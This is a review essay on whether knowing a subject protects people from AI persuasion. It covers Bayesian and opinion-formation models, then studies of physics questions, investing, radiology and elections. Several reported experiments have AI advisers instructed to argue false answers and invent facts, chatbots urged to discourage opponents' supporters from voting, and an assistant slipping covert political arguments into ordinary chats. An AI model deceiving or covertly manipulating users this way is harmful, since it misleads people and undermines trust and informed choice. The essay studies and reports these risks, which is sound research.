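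The expert changes her view less than the novice here because she already has better evidence, even though they trust the chatbot equally. If the chatbot is right, however, the novice ends up closer to the truth.

The expert's resistance weakens as the claims pile up. If the chatbot makes *n* claims that all point to 60 percent, and the listener treats each one as separate evidence, their combined variance is only 100/*n*. With the claim counts from the restricted and unrestricted AI, the result is:

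| Number of claims | Novice moves | Expert moves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 19.6 | 15.0 | 4.6 |
| 37 | 19.9 | 18.0 | 1.8 |

With 37 claims, years of experience make almost no difference. But the same chatbot picked all the claims for the same purpose, so they are not really separate evidence. A listener who remembers this could treat the whole conversation as one message, and the first row would then apply to her again.

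### Hearing a message and accepting it

The washing machine customers both heard the sales pitch. In politics, the people who know least are also the least likely to hear an argument in the first place. The psychologist William McGuire separated receiving a message from yielding to it in the 1960s, and the political scientist John Zaller built on this distinction in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. As Enns (2007) explains in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, Zaller's model multiplies two probabilities:

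*chance of changing one's mind = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received*

Knowledge raises the chance of receiving a message, because informed people follow the news. It lowers the chance of accepting one that conflicts with a person's values, because someone has to know a certain amount about politics to notice the conflict. With invented numbers, the two effects combine like this:

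| Political knowledge | Receives | Accepts | Changes mind, ordinary media | Changes mind if everyone listens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.135 | 0.15 |

In ordinary media, the middle group moves most, because the least informed hear very little and the best informed reject what they hear. When everyone has to listen, as in the last column, the least informed move most, because they accept nearly everything they hear. A study that pays people to talk with a chatbot is close to this second case, so it may overstate how far AI will move uninformed people who are free to ignore it. The pattern also depends on whether the least informed can follow the argument. If they understand only half of a dense, technical message, their figure in the last column drops to 0.40, below the middle group's.

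The evidence is better for the reception half of the model than for the acceptance half. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested both halves on the 1988 Canadian election, in which the main issue was a free trade agreement with the United States. About 65 percent of the most politically aware third of voters knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30 percent of the least aware third. But among voters who did know, the more aware were no better at matching their opinion of the agreement to their values. Over the campaign, voters inclined to oppose the agreement moved against it by similar amounts whether or not they were highly aware.

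Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, maintained that the core of the model still works. He pointed out that the best-informed Americans hold the most consistently partisan opinions, even on issues with no obvious logical connection, such as abortion and taxes. He took this as a sign that they mostly follow political leaders they trust and seldom argue with what they hear. If so, knowledgeable voters resist some arguments mainly because they recognise them as the other side's, rather than because they find mistakes in them. A chatbot that never mentions a party may be harder to recognise as the other side.

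Enns disputes the idea that informed and uninformed people respond differently to the news. He argues that opinion depends on the proportion of messages on each side, and that this proportion can be the same for someone who hears ten messages and someone who hears ninety. In his data on American attitudes to the Vietnam War and defence spending, the most and least informed groups changed their views at the same time and in the same direction.

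Yet his model, applied to a one-sided chatbot, also implies that novices change their views more than experts do. Suppose a novice has heard 10 messages about a policy and an expert has heard 90, with half in favour in each case. If a chatbot gives each of them 30 more messages in favour, the favourable share rises to 35 out of 40 (88 percent) for the novice and 75 out of 120 (63 percent) for the expert.

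### Recognising a sales pitch

A customer who knows nothing about washing machines can still know how shops sell things. Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model describes how people acquire this kind of knowledge and use it to judge both the product and the seller. In the warranty example, a customer who remembers that the shop runs the chatbot might expect its claims to be off by 20 points instead of 10, which raises the message variance to 400. Suspicion helps the novice more because he was relying more on the message: his estimate now moves 10 points instead of 16, while the expert's moves about 1 instead of 4.

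People don't always use the persuasion knowledge they have. The course notes *Persuasion and attitude change* summarise work by Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that people's inferences about a persuader's motive depend on how readily the idea comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. A customer following a lot of facts about bearings and drum seals may have little capacity left to ask why the chatbot is presenting them.

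Temperament matters too, but only in some circumstances. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compared people who focus on avoiding losses with people who focus on making gains. The two groups judged brands similarly when an advertiser's intent to manipulate was obvious and when nothing pointed to it. Gain-focused people reacted like loss-focused people when researchers made them suspicious beforehand. This suggests that a novice may already be able to resist manipulation and need only a reason to be suspicious.

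AI persuasion often gives listeners little reason to be suspicious. Shoppers learn to distrust flattery and countdown clocks, but a list of facts looks like help. In the 2026 experiments, listeners did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI, and their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Knowing that someone will try to persuade them can even make people give in sooner. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) describes earlier work suggesting that people who expect a very persuasive appeal may shift towards it before hearing it, because changing their mind in advance is less embarrassing than losing the argument.

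### Choosing whom to believe

A novice who doubts the chatbot can ask someone else, perhaps a repairer who thinks the warranty is a waste of money. The novice then has to decide which of them to believe, but can't check their statements about drum seals. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers five kinds of evidence a novice might use to make this choice rationally. The table lists them, along with what a persuasive AI could do about each.

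| Evidence available to the novice | What a persuasive AI can do |
|---|---|
| How well each side argues | Answer every objection at once, fluently and at length |
| Whether other experts agree | Cite only those who do |
| Credentials and other experts' ratings | Invent or exaggerate them, though the novice can check elsewhere |
| Interests and biases | Avoid mentioning who gave it instructions |
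| Track record | Very little, if the novice has seen the record himself |

Argument can help even a novice who can't judge any of the evidence. If one adviser answers every point and the other never does, the novice has some reason to think the first adviser knows more. Goldman is warier of quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without superior knowledge. AI makes both signs much less useful. It can write 300 words in under a second and answer objections just as fluently when someone instructs it to argue the opposite side.

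Counting the experts who agree works only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose the novice has no idea whether the warranty is worth buying and consults an adviser who gets such questions right 80 percent of the time. The adviser is four times as likely to recommend the warranty if it is worth buying as if it is not (0.8/0.2), so a recommendation should make the novice 80 percent confident. A recommendation from a second, independent adviser who is equally accurate multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. But if the second adviser repeats whatever the first one says, he would have agreed whether or not the warranty was worth buying, so the novice should stay at 80 percent.

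In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that this principle does not always hold. A follower who chose carefully whom to follow provides some evidence that the leader is reliable. Copies of a single AI model make no such choice, so a second chatbot built on the same model may add little evidence beyond the first.

An adviser's interests can be very informative, and they are often among the easier things for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A shopper can guess the interests behind a retailer's chatbot, but someone who meets a chatbot in a political discussion may not know who is paying for it.

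A track record may be the novice's best evidence. He can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer named, and feel whether an air conditioner works after a repair, even though he couldn't make the prediction or the repair himself. This check fails for services like the camera repair, where the camera works again whether or not it needed a new shutter.

A good track record can also mislead people about AI. Someone may watch an assistant answer hundreds of checkable questions correctly, then encounter the same model on a shop's website, where it has instructions to sell. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent because its instructions changed, so a model's record under one set of instructions is a poor guide to how it will behave under another.

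### When knowledge may not be enough

These arguments mostly favour the expert, but even an expert can't check everything. Conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, so 37 claims is about one every 23 seconds. An economist may know exactly how tariffs work but never have seen the employment figures a chatbot quotes for one region. If she needs two minutes to look up each figure, she can check seven during the conversation and has to judge the rest by the same outward signs as a novice.

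Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have given listeners fewer chances to evaluate its claims and argue back. Opinions formed with little scrutiny usually fade faster, so if they are right, the AI's influence should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but the human persuaders' effect had shrunk by at least as large a proportion.

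The AI's lead over human persuaders was also larger among listeners who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). The pattern is reversed in the warranty table, which assumes that everyone treats each claim as separate evidence. Going from 12 claims to 37 moves the expert another 3 points but the novice only 0.3, because the novice has already moved nearly all the way. The comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that making more claims works especially well on people who know the subject.

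Experts may also be too sure of themselves. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, reviews evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. In the Bayesian example, how far someone moves depends on how accurate she thinks her estimate is. If the washing machine expert thinks she is typically off by 5 points but is really off by 20, she will move 4 points when she should move 16. Moving too little protects her from a dishonest chatbot but also keeps her from learning as much as she should from an honest one. Mizrahi's argument is about judgments under uncertainty, so it has less force where an expert knows the relevant fact, such as the going price of a camera.

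### What each account predicts

The accounts agree that novices will often move more than experts, but they disagree about when.

| Account | Who should move more | What should change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of prior belief | Novices | Many claims that listeners count separately bring experts closer to novices |
| Reception and acceptance | The moderately informed in ordinary media, novices when everyone listens | An argument too difficult for novices to follow |
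| Persuasion knowledge | People who don't recognise the attempt, whatever they know about the subject | A visible motive, and enough attention to spare |
| Goldman's outward signs | Novices, towards whichever side is more fluent | A track record or an interest that they can check |
| Overload | Neither, if the claims are unfamiliar and arrive quickly | Time to check, which should help experts more |
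| Overconfidence | Novices, even when the message is true | Evidence that shows experts how often they are wrong |

Some of these predictions call for different experiments. Slowing the AI down without changing its claims would test overload, because the Bayesian formula contains no term for speed. Reminding people of the seller's motive should help subject experts and novices alike if both lack persuasion knowledge. Researchers need both true and false messages to tell sound resistance from overconfidence, since a well-informed expert should resist mainly the false ones, while an overconfident expert will resist both.

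## Experiments that measured expertise

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that used both true and false messages about questions with known answers. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. For example, they had to choose whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth at the same size is smoother. They got about half of the questions right, which is no better than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct.

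### What people learn from a bad adviser

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Helpful advisers always argued for the correct answer, unhelpful ones never did, and mixed ones did so half the time. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 undergraduates, ended on a question the participant felt unsure about. The third, with 420 undergraduates, ended on one the participant had answered correctly with about 95 percent confidence, so the adviser always had to argue for a false answer. The table shows the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in the last conversation.

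| Last question | Feedback | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of the answer | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of the answer | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on an adviser that had misled them, although most of those who felt unsure still followed it. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row did about as well as one that had been right every time, since the difference between 48 and 38 percent could easily be chance. People's trust in the AI was high from the first conversation, so a good record could add little to it.

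People without feedback did resist some of the errors. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted 81 percent of its true answers and only 48 percent of its false ones. But this did not make them warier of the same adviser later. Participants with feedback could tell that the unhelpful adviser was often wrong, but they did not identify its motive, which persuasion knowledge should help people do. They thought it was about as likely to be making honest errors as following instructions to mislead.

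For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited American adults online and compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. Everyone received feedback. On the last question, 90 percent of people followed an AI that had always been right, and 55 percent followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Human advisers may have gained little from a good record because they often explained even correct answers badly. When arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the AI.

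### Why more study did not mean more resistance

Jones and colleagues also asked participants how much they had studied physics, logic and probability, on a five-point scale from "none" to a college major or professional training. People who reported more study were more accurate and more confident, but they were no better at resisting the adviser. The combined result had a p-value of .40, meaning that a relationship at least this strong would appear 40 percent of the time if none existed. In probability, people who had studied more were slightly easier to persuade, but this may also be due to chance, given the number of tests.

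This is weaker evidence against expertise than it looks. Only 3 percent of the ratings were at the top of the scale, and the ratings measured how much people had studied, not what they remembered. They also only weakly predicted who knew the answers. If the reported coefficient refers to one step on the scale, accuracy rose from roughly 46 percent at the bottom to 53 percent at the top. The researchers had picked questions that people tend to find difficult, and a physics course may not have covered, for example, the smoothness of billiard balls.

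The choice of the last question also removed much of an expert's usual advantage. In the washing machine example, the repairer resisted the chatbot because she was initially surer of her estimate. Here, the researchers chose each person's last question based on that person's confidence, so experts and novices started out about equally sure. The null result therefore suggests that studying the subject added little protection beyond any that came from greater confidence. We can't infer from it how experts would fare on questions where they are surer than novices.

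Confidence helped people who were right resist the AI. The AI's estimated chance of talking someone out of a correct answer was 82 percent when the person was 50 percent confident and 60 percent when they were 90 percent confident. Among people who started with a wrong answer, the AI's chance fell only from 83 to 77 percent over the same range of confidence. That looks more like sound resistance than stubbornness. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

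Need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how willing a person is to think hard about arguments, predicted resistance in the first three experiments. A person one standard deviation above average was about 4 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's answer. After correction for multiple tests, this result narrowly missed significance (p = .054), but the matching result for changes in confidence was significant (p = .009). The effect was much smaller than that of feedback, which cut the unhelpful adviser's success by 27 points in the third experiment. The measure also relied on three self-report questions, which people answered after the conversations.

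The students all came from one American university, and nobody earned anything for a correct answer. People might think harder with their own money at stake, and the extra effort may help experts more because they know what to check.

Knowledge and careful thinking may protect against different tactics. In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how 602 people reacted to deceptive AI-written messages about contested social issues. People who knew little about the topic changed their opinions especially strongly when a message distorted information or exploited uncertainty. People who scored low on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether someone questions a tempting wrong answer, were more vulnerable to misleading framing and to messages that manipulated the topic itself. In separate interviews, ten participants thought aloud as they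 read. Some distrusted particular details but still found the overall story convincing, so noticing a doubtful detail may not be enough to keep someone from being persuaded.

### Investors who already had an opinion

A study of financial advice gives tentative evidence for the opposite of the physics result. For *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) recruited 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market before. Participants read real market data and a written case for and against each of three unnamed drug companies, then ranked the companies as long-term investments. They discussed the ranking with GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again. The researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible orders to argue for, regardless of what the participant thought. All six were defensible, so moving towards the AI's ranking made a participant's answer neither better nor worse.

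The main purpose was to test personalisation. When the AI connected its arguments to the participant's job, income, family circumstances and values, 59.2 percent of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent when it did not. Matching the AI's writing style to the participant's personality had no clear effect. The experiment was preregistered, but the comparison by expertise was exploratory. The researchers asked participants to rate their own investing experience and compared the 152 who chose "beginner" or "intermediate" with the 88 who chose "advanced" or "expert".

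The researchers measured movement by how much closer a participant's ranking came to the AI's. They calculated the distance between the two rankings by adding up how many places apart each company stood. Someone who began with B, A, C when the AI favoured A, B, C had a distance of 2, because A and B were each one place off. Adopting the AI's ranking would reduce that distance to 0, which would count as a movement of 2, and the largest possible movement was 4.

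| Outcome | Less experienced | More experienced | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 52.0% | 38.6% | No |
| Average movement towards the AI | 1.40 | 0.96 | No |
| Felt influenced, from 1 to 7 | 5.14 | 4.29 | Yes |
| Gain in confidence, on a 100-point scale | 8.8 | 4.0 | Yes |

Less experienced investors moved 0.28 standard deviations further than more experienced ones, which is a small gap. The share who changed their ranking was 13 percentage points higher among the less experienced, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 26. Rahman and colleagues therefore have better evidence that less experienced investors *felt* more influenced than that they moved further. Personalisation did not clearly help the AI more with one group than with the other. The more experienced investors rated the AI as more ethical and sincere, so distrust of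 its character probably does not explain why they moved less.

The simplest explanation for the difference between this study's result and the result on the physics questions is that expertise gives modest protection, which neither study could measure precisely. A real effect could then produce a null result in one and a borderline result in the other.

The investment and physics tasks may also have required different kinds of expertise. An experienced investor can apply a settled view about how much risk to accept or how much to pay for growth to companies she has never seen, but a physics graduate's general training may not settle a puzzle about a particular object. The investment AI could also use only numbers and arguments that were on the participant's screen. The advisers in the physics study made false statements in 94 percent of the conversations in which they argued for a false answer,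 and rejecting an invented fact often takes specific knowledge.

Another possibility is that the investors who called themselves advanced were just more confident, and so resisted advice of any quality. There was no correct ranking, so the researchers could not tell good judgment from overconfidence. A short test of investing knowledge would have helped. The comparison also had few real novices. Only 35 participants called themselves beginners, and 92 percent of the sample owned stocks at the time.

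### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Radiology allows a sharper comparison because researchers can check a doctor's training and score the decisions. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. The residents had to choose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan. In about half of the cases each resident saw, the estimate was wrong by at least 33 percentage points. The study tests how far people defer to a wrong AI that does not argue with them.

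| | Correct decision, AI right | Correct decision, AI wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.4 |

When the AI gave a low risk estimate for a cancerous case, early-stage residents made the right decision 48 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent when its estimate was correct. This drop was 30.6 percentage points larger than the drop among advanced residents, a very large moderator effect. The advanced residents had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, which the researchers verified from training records, so this measure of expertise matched the task much more closely than self-rated knowledge of physics or investing.

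However, each group had only ten residents, and the experiment had no condition without AI. The correct estimates may have helped the early-stage residents reach 77.3 percent, so part of their 32-point fall could be the loss of that help rather than harm from bad advice.

Another study suggests that even long experience may only partly protect radiologists from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

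The advanced residents may have done better than these veterans because their task made the errors easier to catch. Their AI was wrong about half the time, by wide margins, and the written cases stated findings that a radiologist would have to see in an image. An AI that is usually right and whose mistakes are hard to spot could be more dangerous to an expert. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

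The same review describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the baseline. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which fully qualified physicians using a leading language model also deferred to it when it was wrong.

Less experienced doctors may also gain more when the AI is right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that non-specialists and resident doctors can benefit from AI assistance but are more likely to accept it uncritically. If so, deferring to the AI could help or harm them overall, depending on how often it is wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

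### Does it help to know AI?

People who understand AI may be harder to persuade even when they know little about the subject. Research by Jillian Fisher, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, suggests that people who are more familiar with how AI models work are less easily persuaded by them, possibly because they know the models make mistakes (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Science News, 2025). She was commenting on political chatbots, and the finding may not apply to someone buying a camera.

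Using AI often is not the same as understanding it. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants without feedback relied on the adviser as much in later conversations as in early ones. In the fourth, 94 percent of those who talked with the AI correctly recognized it as an AI, and most of them still followed its advice. Among the investors, 77 percent used AI tools at least daily, yet nearly half of the whole sample changed their rankings. The investor figures do not compare heavy and light users, so they cannot show whether regular use helps a little, does nothing or makes people more trusting.

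Finding out when a particular AI is wrong seems to help. Participants in the physics study learned this from feedback, while the advanced residents could work it out themselves. On a scale from 1 to 5, the advanced residents' median confidence in the AI was 5 when its estimate was right and 1 when it was wrong. For early-stage residents, the medians were 4 and 3. Learning how far to trust an AI may therefore depend on knowing the subject or having another way to check its answers.

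Knowing that AI makes mistakes may also prepare buyers poorly for an AI that works for a seller. A buyer who expects occasional, random errors may not expect all the errors to raise the price.

| Study | Measure of expertise | Outcome | Did expertise protect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Self-rated study of physics, logic and probability | Switching to the AI's answer | No sign of it |
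| Yeo and colleagues | Prior knowledge of the topic | Opinion change after deceptive messages | Yes, especially against distorted information |
| Rahman and colleagues | Self-rated investing experience | Movement towards an assigned stock ranking | Possibly, but the gap was not significant after correction |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Stage of residency and a breast-imaging rotation | Correct decisions despite wrong AI estimates | Yes, almost completely, in a very small sample |
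| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | Experience as a radiologist | Correct ratings despite wrong suggestions | Partly |
| Fisher's research, in Science News | Familiarity with how AI models work | Susceptibility to AI persuasion | Apparently, but reported in a political context |

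## Voters with little political knowledge

Political conversations are harder to score than mammogram readings because two voters can disagree about a candidate without either being wrong. Researchers can still measure how much an AI changes people's views and whether it changes uninformed people's views more. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs.

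### Four votes

In the US experiment, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Each person first named the policy or personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them, and the AI focused on that. The researchers told the AI whom the person planned to vote for and instructed it to be respectful and fact-based, to win support for its candidate, and to encourage that candidate's supporters to vote while discouraging the opponent's supporters from voting. Participants rated their preference before and after the conversation on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump).

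The Canadian and Polish experiments were much the same, except that everyone discussed a policy and the researchers barred some of the AIs from using facts and evidence. In Massachusetts, people without a strong view talked with an AI that argued either for or against the measure. People with a strong view either talked with an AI that argued against that view or were in a control group.

| Vote | Participants | Gap in points between people who met opposing AIs | Gap when the AIs avoided facts |
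|---|---|---|---|
| US president | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested |
| Canadian federal election | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Polish president | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| Psychedelics measure, people without a strong view | 193 | 22.7 | not tested |

The gaps compare people who talked to one side's AI with people who talked to the other side's, so they are not directly comparable to the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured against a neutral conversation. If the two AIs in each pair were about equally persuasive, each moved its listeners by roughly half the gap, or about 1.5 points in the US and 5 in Canada and Poland. About a third of the US effect remained at a follow-up an average of 41 days later.

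The differences between the four votes may reflect how much people already knew. Lin and colleagues suggest that the US effect was small partly because Americans had already heard a lot about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. People in Massachusetts had probably heard far less about psychedelics policy. Even strong opponents of the measure moved 14.8 points towards it compared with the control group, though strong supporters moved only 5.6 points away from it. This fits the Bayesian account, in which new evidence moves people less when they have already seen a lot of evidence.

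But the votes also differed in other ways. The US has a two-party system, and the US chatbots may have sent a mixed message by trying to win over opponents while discouraging them from voting.

### Were the least informed the most persuadable?

*AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, a Scientific American article about this study and the UK experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports that people less informed about politics were the most persuadable. It gives no figure or source for this.

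The closest evidence on these voters comes from *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the peer review file for the Lin study. When a referee asked whether some groups were more susceptible than others, the researchers replied that, across their experiments, the AI had smaller effects on people who were more involved in politics and larger effects on people who trusted AI. The effects were still statistically significant among highly involved people and those with little trust in AI. Gender, education and race made no clear difference, but there was some evidence that the effects were smaller for older people.

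The researchers analyzed education, political interest and political involvement, but they did not test what participants knew about politics. Someone who canvasses for a party every weekend may resist the other side's chatbot out of loyalty, without knowing much about either candidate's tax plan. If knowledge strongly protected people from persuasion, more educated participants would probably have changed their views less, but the researchers found no sign of that.

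The analysis was also exploratory. The researchers used causal forests, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits participants into groups to find traits associated with larger or smaller effects. The method ranks traits by how often it uses them to make a split. Trust in AI ranked first in Canada, and age ranked first in Poland. A high rank does not show that the trait caused the difference in effects. Because the method searches about twenty traits at once, an unexpected pattern also needs to be confirmed in a new sample.

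Regular use of AI did not appear to make people harder to persuade either. In Canada, the persuasion effect was if anything larger among people who often used AI models (p = .08), and in Poland there was no clear relationship.

The press statement may still be correct, but checking it would take a test of what participants knew.

### A test planned in advance

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, preregistered a test of six moderators. They recruited 1,523 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and showed each of them four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, a computer randomly assigned them to a three-minute chat with an AI or to no chat. Some of the AIs were told to argue the conservative or liberal side, and one was told to present both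 sides. Others had no instructions to argue for anything but had leaned one way in the researchers' earlier tests. Participants then said whether they supported or opposed the proposal.

Instructing the AI to argue increased movement towards its side by 10.6 percentage points compared with having it discuss the topic naturally. The natural conversations had no detectable effect, and the data were precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had defined in advance as meaningful. A political leaning found in tests of a model may therefore have little effect on its users unless someone tells the model to persuade them.

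After correction for multiple tests, the AIs' effect did not differ significantly by trust in AI models, familiarity with them, belief in their neutrality, breadth of news consumption or interest in politics. The paper concludes that the effect is not limited to the least informed. This study did not test political knowledge either, so news breadth and political interest have to serve as proxies.

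How much protection could the study have missed? Among people who met an AI with instructions to argue, the odds of taking the conservative side were about 3.3 times as high after a conservative AI as after a liberal one. (Odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening.) The estimate for political interest multiplies this ratio by 0.76 for each standard deviation of extra interest:

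| Political interest | Estimated odds ratio |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 4.3 |
| Average | 3.3 |
| One standard deviation above average | 2.5 |

These figures suggest that uninterested people were considerably easier to persuade, but the true difference could be large or close to zero. The p-value was .049 before correction, which implies a 95 percent confidence interval for the multiplier from about 0.58 to just under 1. A study this precise would have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the multiplier were about 0.68 or lower. That would mean an odds ratio of 4.9 for the less interested group and 2.2 for the more interested group, and the difference would have to be even larger after correcting for multiple tests. The study therefore had a good chance of detecting strong protection but could easily have missed a moderate amount.

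In the natural conversations, the estimate for political interest was reversed, with more interested people moving further towards the AI's side. Aldahoul and colleagues consider both results noise. With six traits tested in three sets of conversations, chance alone would produce about one result with a p-value below .05. The natural conversations are also weak evidence about what protects people from persuasion, because the AI did not persuade people in them on average.

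The sixth moderator was whether the AI argued against the participant's own party. Participants moved less when it did, a difference that was significant when all conversations were pooled but not within either type alone. Lin and colleagues found the reverse, with their AIs having the largest effects on people who initially supported the other candidate. The different measures may explain some of this. In Lin and colleagues' study, a Harris supporter who moves from 5 to 10 on a 100-point scale counts as persuaded, while in the other study a person who opposes a proposal slightly less firmly than before still answers "oppose". Supporters of the AI's own candidate were also often already at 0 or 100, so they could not move further toward that candidate.

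### Learning something or being misled

When an AI changes a voter's opinion, the voter may have learned something or been misled. Voters with little political knowledge have more to gain from accurate claims and are less able to recognise false ones.

Much of the AI's persuasive effect in the Lin experiments came from facts and evidence. When the researchers told the AI not to use them, the gap shrank by 59 percent in Canada and 78 percent in Poland. The AI used stories and metaphors instead, in one case comparing Mark Carney, the Liberal candidate, to a ship's captain and a gardener. The instructions also ruled out reasoned argument, which one referee objected to, so the test did not fully isolate the effect of facts and evidence.

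The AI arguing for Trump made many more inaccurate claims than the one arguing for Harris, even though both had instructions to be fact-based. Lin and colleagues checked the claims with another AI and compared its ratings with those of a politically balanced group of people. They found the same imbalance when they generated opening messages with 12 different models. The AIs arguing for right-leaning candidates in Canada and Poland were also less accurate.

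Some of these claims were selective rather than invented. In one conversation, the persuasive AI credited Trump's tax reforms with strong economic growth. The fact-checking AI rated this inaccurate because much of the growth continued a trend that had begun under Barack Obama. In another, the persuasive AI claimed that Harris had been unwavering on issues where she had changed her position. A voter who remembers the earlier growth or Harris's earlier positions can spot the omission, but someone who does not follow politics has no particular reason to look for one.

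Inaccuracy did not make the AIs more persuasive. The AI arguing for Trump was no more effective than the one arguing for Harris, and US conversations about policy were both more accurate and more persuasive than those about personal qualities. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than the truth. This suggests that a campaign would not gain persuasiveness by lying, but listeners could still be misled by false claims.

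Much then depends on which AI a voter happens to use. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know", even when the models are instructed to be truthful. To find out whether voters learned anything, researchers would have to ask them factual questions before and after the conversation, including some about facts the AI had a reason to leave out.

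### Who has these conversations?

People in these experiments talked about politics because researchers paid them to. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign would face a major challenge in getting voters to choose such a conversation, especially supporters of the other side, whose views shifted most.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant resembling ChatGPT and gave registered voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to one of three groups for the next eight weeks. In the stealth group, the assistant looked for natural openings to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could make such an argument at most once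 per conversation, in a sentence or two. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as far. On whether the government should pay every adult citizen about $1,500 a month, support shifted in the intended direction by about 1 percentage point in the stealth group and 21 points in the overt group.

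The assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of the stealth group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters about the economy. They had chosen basic income because it comes up more easily than most political topics.

The rarity of openings explains only part of the weak effect. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who received at least one argument on the intended side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives an estimate for the people the arguments reached:

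*0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations*

Limited reach roughly halved the assistant's effect. Even if the assistant had reached everyone, the effect would have been about a fifth of what one overt conversation achieved, because the message was weaker. A typical stealth conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the overt one. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey, since it was larger among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours.

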